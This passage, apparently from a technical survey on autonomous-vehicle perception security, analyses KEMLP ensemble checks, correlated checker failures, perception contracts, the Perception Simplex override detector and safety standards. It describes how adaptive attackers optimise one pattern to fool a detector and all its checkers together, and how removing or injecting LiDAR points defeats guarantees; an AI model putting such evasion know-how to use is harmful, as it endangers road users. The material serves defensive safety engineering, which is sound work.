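| False rate $\epsilon$ | How often it finds the word on another sign | How often it misses the octagon on a stop sign |

KEMLP gives each possible answer $o$ (1 for a stop sign, 0 for anything else) the score

$$b_o + w_*\,[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,[o \Rightarrow s_j]$$

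and chooses the answer with the higher one. Here $s_*$ is the main classifier's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the answers of the permissive and preventative models, and $b_o$ is a constant. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ come from training.

Suppose an attack makes the main classifier report a speed limit sign as a stop sign. The main classifier has weight 1, the octagon detector has weight 2, and the constants are zero. The octagon detector finds no octagon, so "stop sign" scores 1 and "another sign" scores 2. The word detector finds nothing, which satisfies its rule for either answer, so it doesn't affect the choice. KEMLP therefore corrects the label.

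Accuracy grows with the number of models because independent errors tend to cancel out. If each model favours the right answer on average, the expected lead of that answer grows in proportion to the number of models, while random variation grows only with its square root. For $n$ models of each type with identical rates, Gürel and colleagues state that the average accuracy $A$ on clean and attacked inputs satisfies

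$$A \ge 1 - \exp\left(-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2\right)$$

even if the main classifier is wrong on every attacked input.

The exponent appears to be too large by a factor of two. With 100 models of each type, $\alpha = 0.6$, $\epsilon = 0.4$, and equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, the formula limits the error rate to 0.03%, but a direct calculation of the majority vote gives 0.22%. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for independent votes, has $n$ in the exponent instead of $2n$. The error rate still falls exponentially, so the main conclusion holds.

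This table shows the accuracy of the majority vote, calculated directly under the same assumptions.

| Models of each type | $\alpha = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.6$, $\epsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 50 | Over 99.99% | 98% |

Another theorem gives a condition under which KEMLP is guaranteed to outperform the main classifier alone. If the main classifier is 90% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs and the other models have the better rates in the table, the simplified condition requires 15 models of each type. Gürel and colleagues have a tighter version, and in practice the vote would help with far fewer models. Still, a system with three or four checkers may get no guarantee from this condition.

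In the KEMLP experiments, physical attacks on stop signs reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 5%, and KEMLP raised it to 87.5%. These two percentages are consistent with a test of only 40 images. Under the strongest of the attacks that slightly changed every pixel, KEMLP raised accuracy only from 3.6% to 26.1%. In these tests, the attackers with full knowledge designed their attacks to fool only the main classifier, not KEMLP's other models.

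### When one attack fools every checker

The theorem assumes that the models err independently once the true label is fixed and it is known whether the input is under attack. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same attack in

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$$

of cases. If they all miss the same attacks, the figure is 10%, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

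A small correlation between the checkers is enough to remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose the three checkers always succeed or fail together on one attack in ten and are independent on the rest. All three then miss 1.09% of attacks, about 11 times as many as if they were fully independent.

The 0.1% applies to a randomly chosen attack, but an adaptive attacker searches for patterns that all three checkers miss. Even if the checkers' misses are fully independent, someone who tries 1,000 patterns on a copy of the system has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets past all three. If the misses depend on the pattern and not on chance conditions such as the light, the attacker can then reuse that pattern. Optimising one pattern against all three models at once is usually faster than trying many, as the attack on SCEME showed for a detector and its checker.

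Muller and colleagues chose models for VOGUES whose weaknesses differ from those of the detector and tracker. An attack on the detector is therefore less likely to fool the check by accident, but an attack designed to fool both could still succeed.

### How much perception error is safe?

A perception contract specifies how large a perception error the controller can tolerate while remaining provably safe. Engineers can test perception against that limit instead of a general benchmark.

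Suppose the vehicle estimates the distance to a stationary object with an error of at most $e$. It needs a distance $d$ to stop and starts braking when the estimate falls to $d + g$, where $g$ is the planned gap between the stopped vehicle and the object. The true distance at that moment is at least $d + g - e$, so the actual gap is at least

$$g - e$$

A distance error of up to 2 metres is therefore safe if the planned gap exceeds 2 metres. For example, at 30 mph with hard braking and a planned gap of 3 metres, the vehicle starts braking when the estimated distance to the object is 18 metres. The true distance is between 16 and 20 metres, so the vehicle stops 1 to 5 metres short of the object.

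The proof also needs assumptions about everything after perception. If braking starts 0.1 seconds after the measurement, the vehicle travels another 1.3 metres, so the planned gap must exceed 3.3 metres. On a slightly slippery road, where the vehicle brakes at 5 instead of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows by 3 metres, which uses up the whole gap in the example.

Such a contract is stricter than a detection benchmark for nearby objects and more lenient for distant ones. If the system calculates distance from the height of a box, the contract allows the box around a pedestrian 18 metres away to be at most about 10% too short. A benchmark with an overlap threshold of 0.5 would accept a box nearly 50% too short. At 60 metres, an error of 15 metres is harmless if the estimate becomes accurate before the vehicle has to brake. A complete contract also has to require the system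 to report the object, since a missed object has no distance estimate.

Someone still has to verify that perception stays within the limit. Ordinary tests can provide evidence of this for normal driving. If 3,000 independent cases contain no error above 2 metres, the true rate of such errors is probably below 0.1% in similar conditions. But an attacker creates conditions that the sample doesn't contain. In the attack on OpenPilot's distance estimates, for example, the average error at close range would break the 2-metre contract even after the researchers retrained the model.

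The other guarantees don't limit the distance error. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker certify that a box overlaps the object, and KEMLP's theorem is about labels. A vehicle could check the limit while driving by comparing its distance estimate with a LiDAR measurement, but the contract would then depend on nobody attacking the LiDAR.

### A simple detector that can override the learned one

Another approach is to make safety depend on a component that engineers can analyse. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposed this as a way to prevent collisions caused by faults in obstacle detection. A simple obstacle detector runs beside the learned one and can override it when the learned detector misses something in the vehicle's path. The simple detector doesn't need to distinguish a pedestrian from a bin, because the vehicle should stop for either.

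For example, suppose the simple detector reports any group of at least 20 laser points above the road in the vehicle's path. By the earlier estimate from KITTI, a pedestrian at a distance of $r$ metres returns about $25{,}600/r^2$ points, so the detector finds pedestrians up to 36 metres away. If the vehicle brakes hard and without delay, it can stop in time from speeds up to 46 mph. It is harder to derive a comparable limit for a neural network with millions of parameters.

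The calculation also shows how an attack would weaken the guarantee. If an attacker removes 90% of the pedestrian's laser points, the detection range falls to 11 metres and the safe speed to 26 mph. If the attacker removes all of them, no speed is safe. A learned detector that uses the same LiDAR may fail at the same time, so the two detectors aren't independent.

False laser points cause the opposite problem. They would make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, because the simple detector can't distinguish a wall of injected points from a real wall. Engineers could add a consistency check that cancels the override for suspected false obstacles, but the collision guarantee would then also depend on that check. An override that can only cause braking keeps the guarantee simple but makes it easier to stop the vehicle with false points.

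### What safety standards require

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that two safety standards, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, also connect model errors with system failures. According to them, both standards emphasise the parts of the input space that matter for safety and how particular types of errors contribute to failures. For the stop-sign attacks, the relevant evidence would include how often the detector misses the sign just before the car has to brake.

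The paper also cites two works on why this evidence is hard to provide. Salay and colleagues found a missing link between safety requirements for the system and performance guarantees for its components. Burton concluded that assurance for machine learning needs probabilities, a causal account of how a model's weaknesses lead to system failures, and more than one form of evidence.

In its simplest form, an argument of this kind multiplies three numbers. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the vehicle once every 1,000 hours, the detector misses 0.1% of these pedestrians, and the rest of the system fails to prevent a collision after 1% of those misses. The expected rate is then one collision every 100 million hours. An attacker who can reliably hide a pedestrian raises the detector's miss rate from 0.1% to almost 100%. If the attack also affects the other safeguards, their 1% failure rate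 rises too. Data from normal driving can't determine either rate under attack.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. Yan and Yin relate adversarial examples to this concept, which makes sense for a sticker that exposes a weakness in a working model. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a manufacturer would need a separate analysis for attacks such as false timestamps inside the vehicle's network.

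Regulators have to decide how much of this evidence to demand before a vehicle may drive on public roads. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations was due to vote on a regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026. If a rule lets manufacturers choose which attacks to test, a vehicle could pass with strong evidence that it resists printed patches but no evidence that it resists false laser points.
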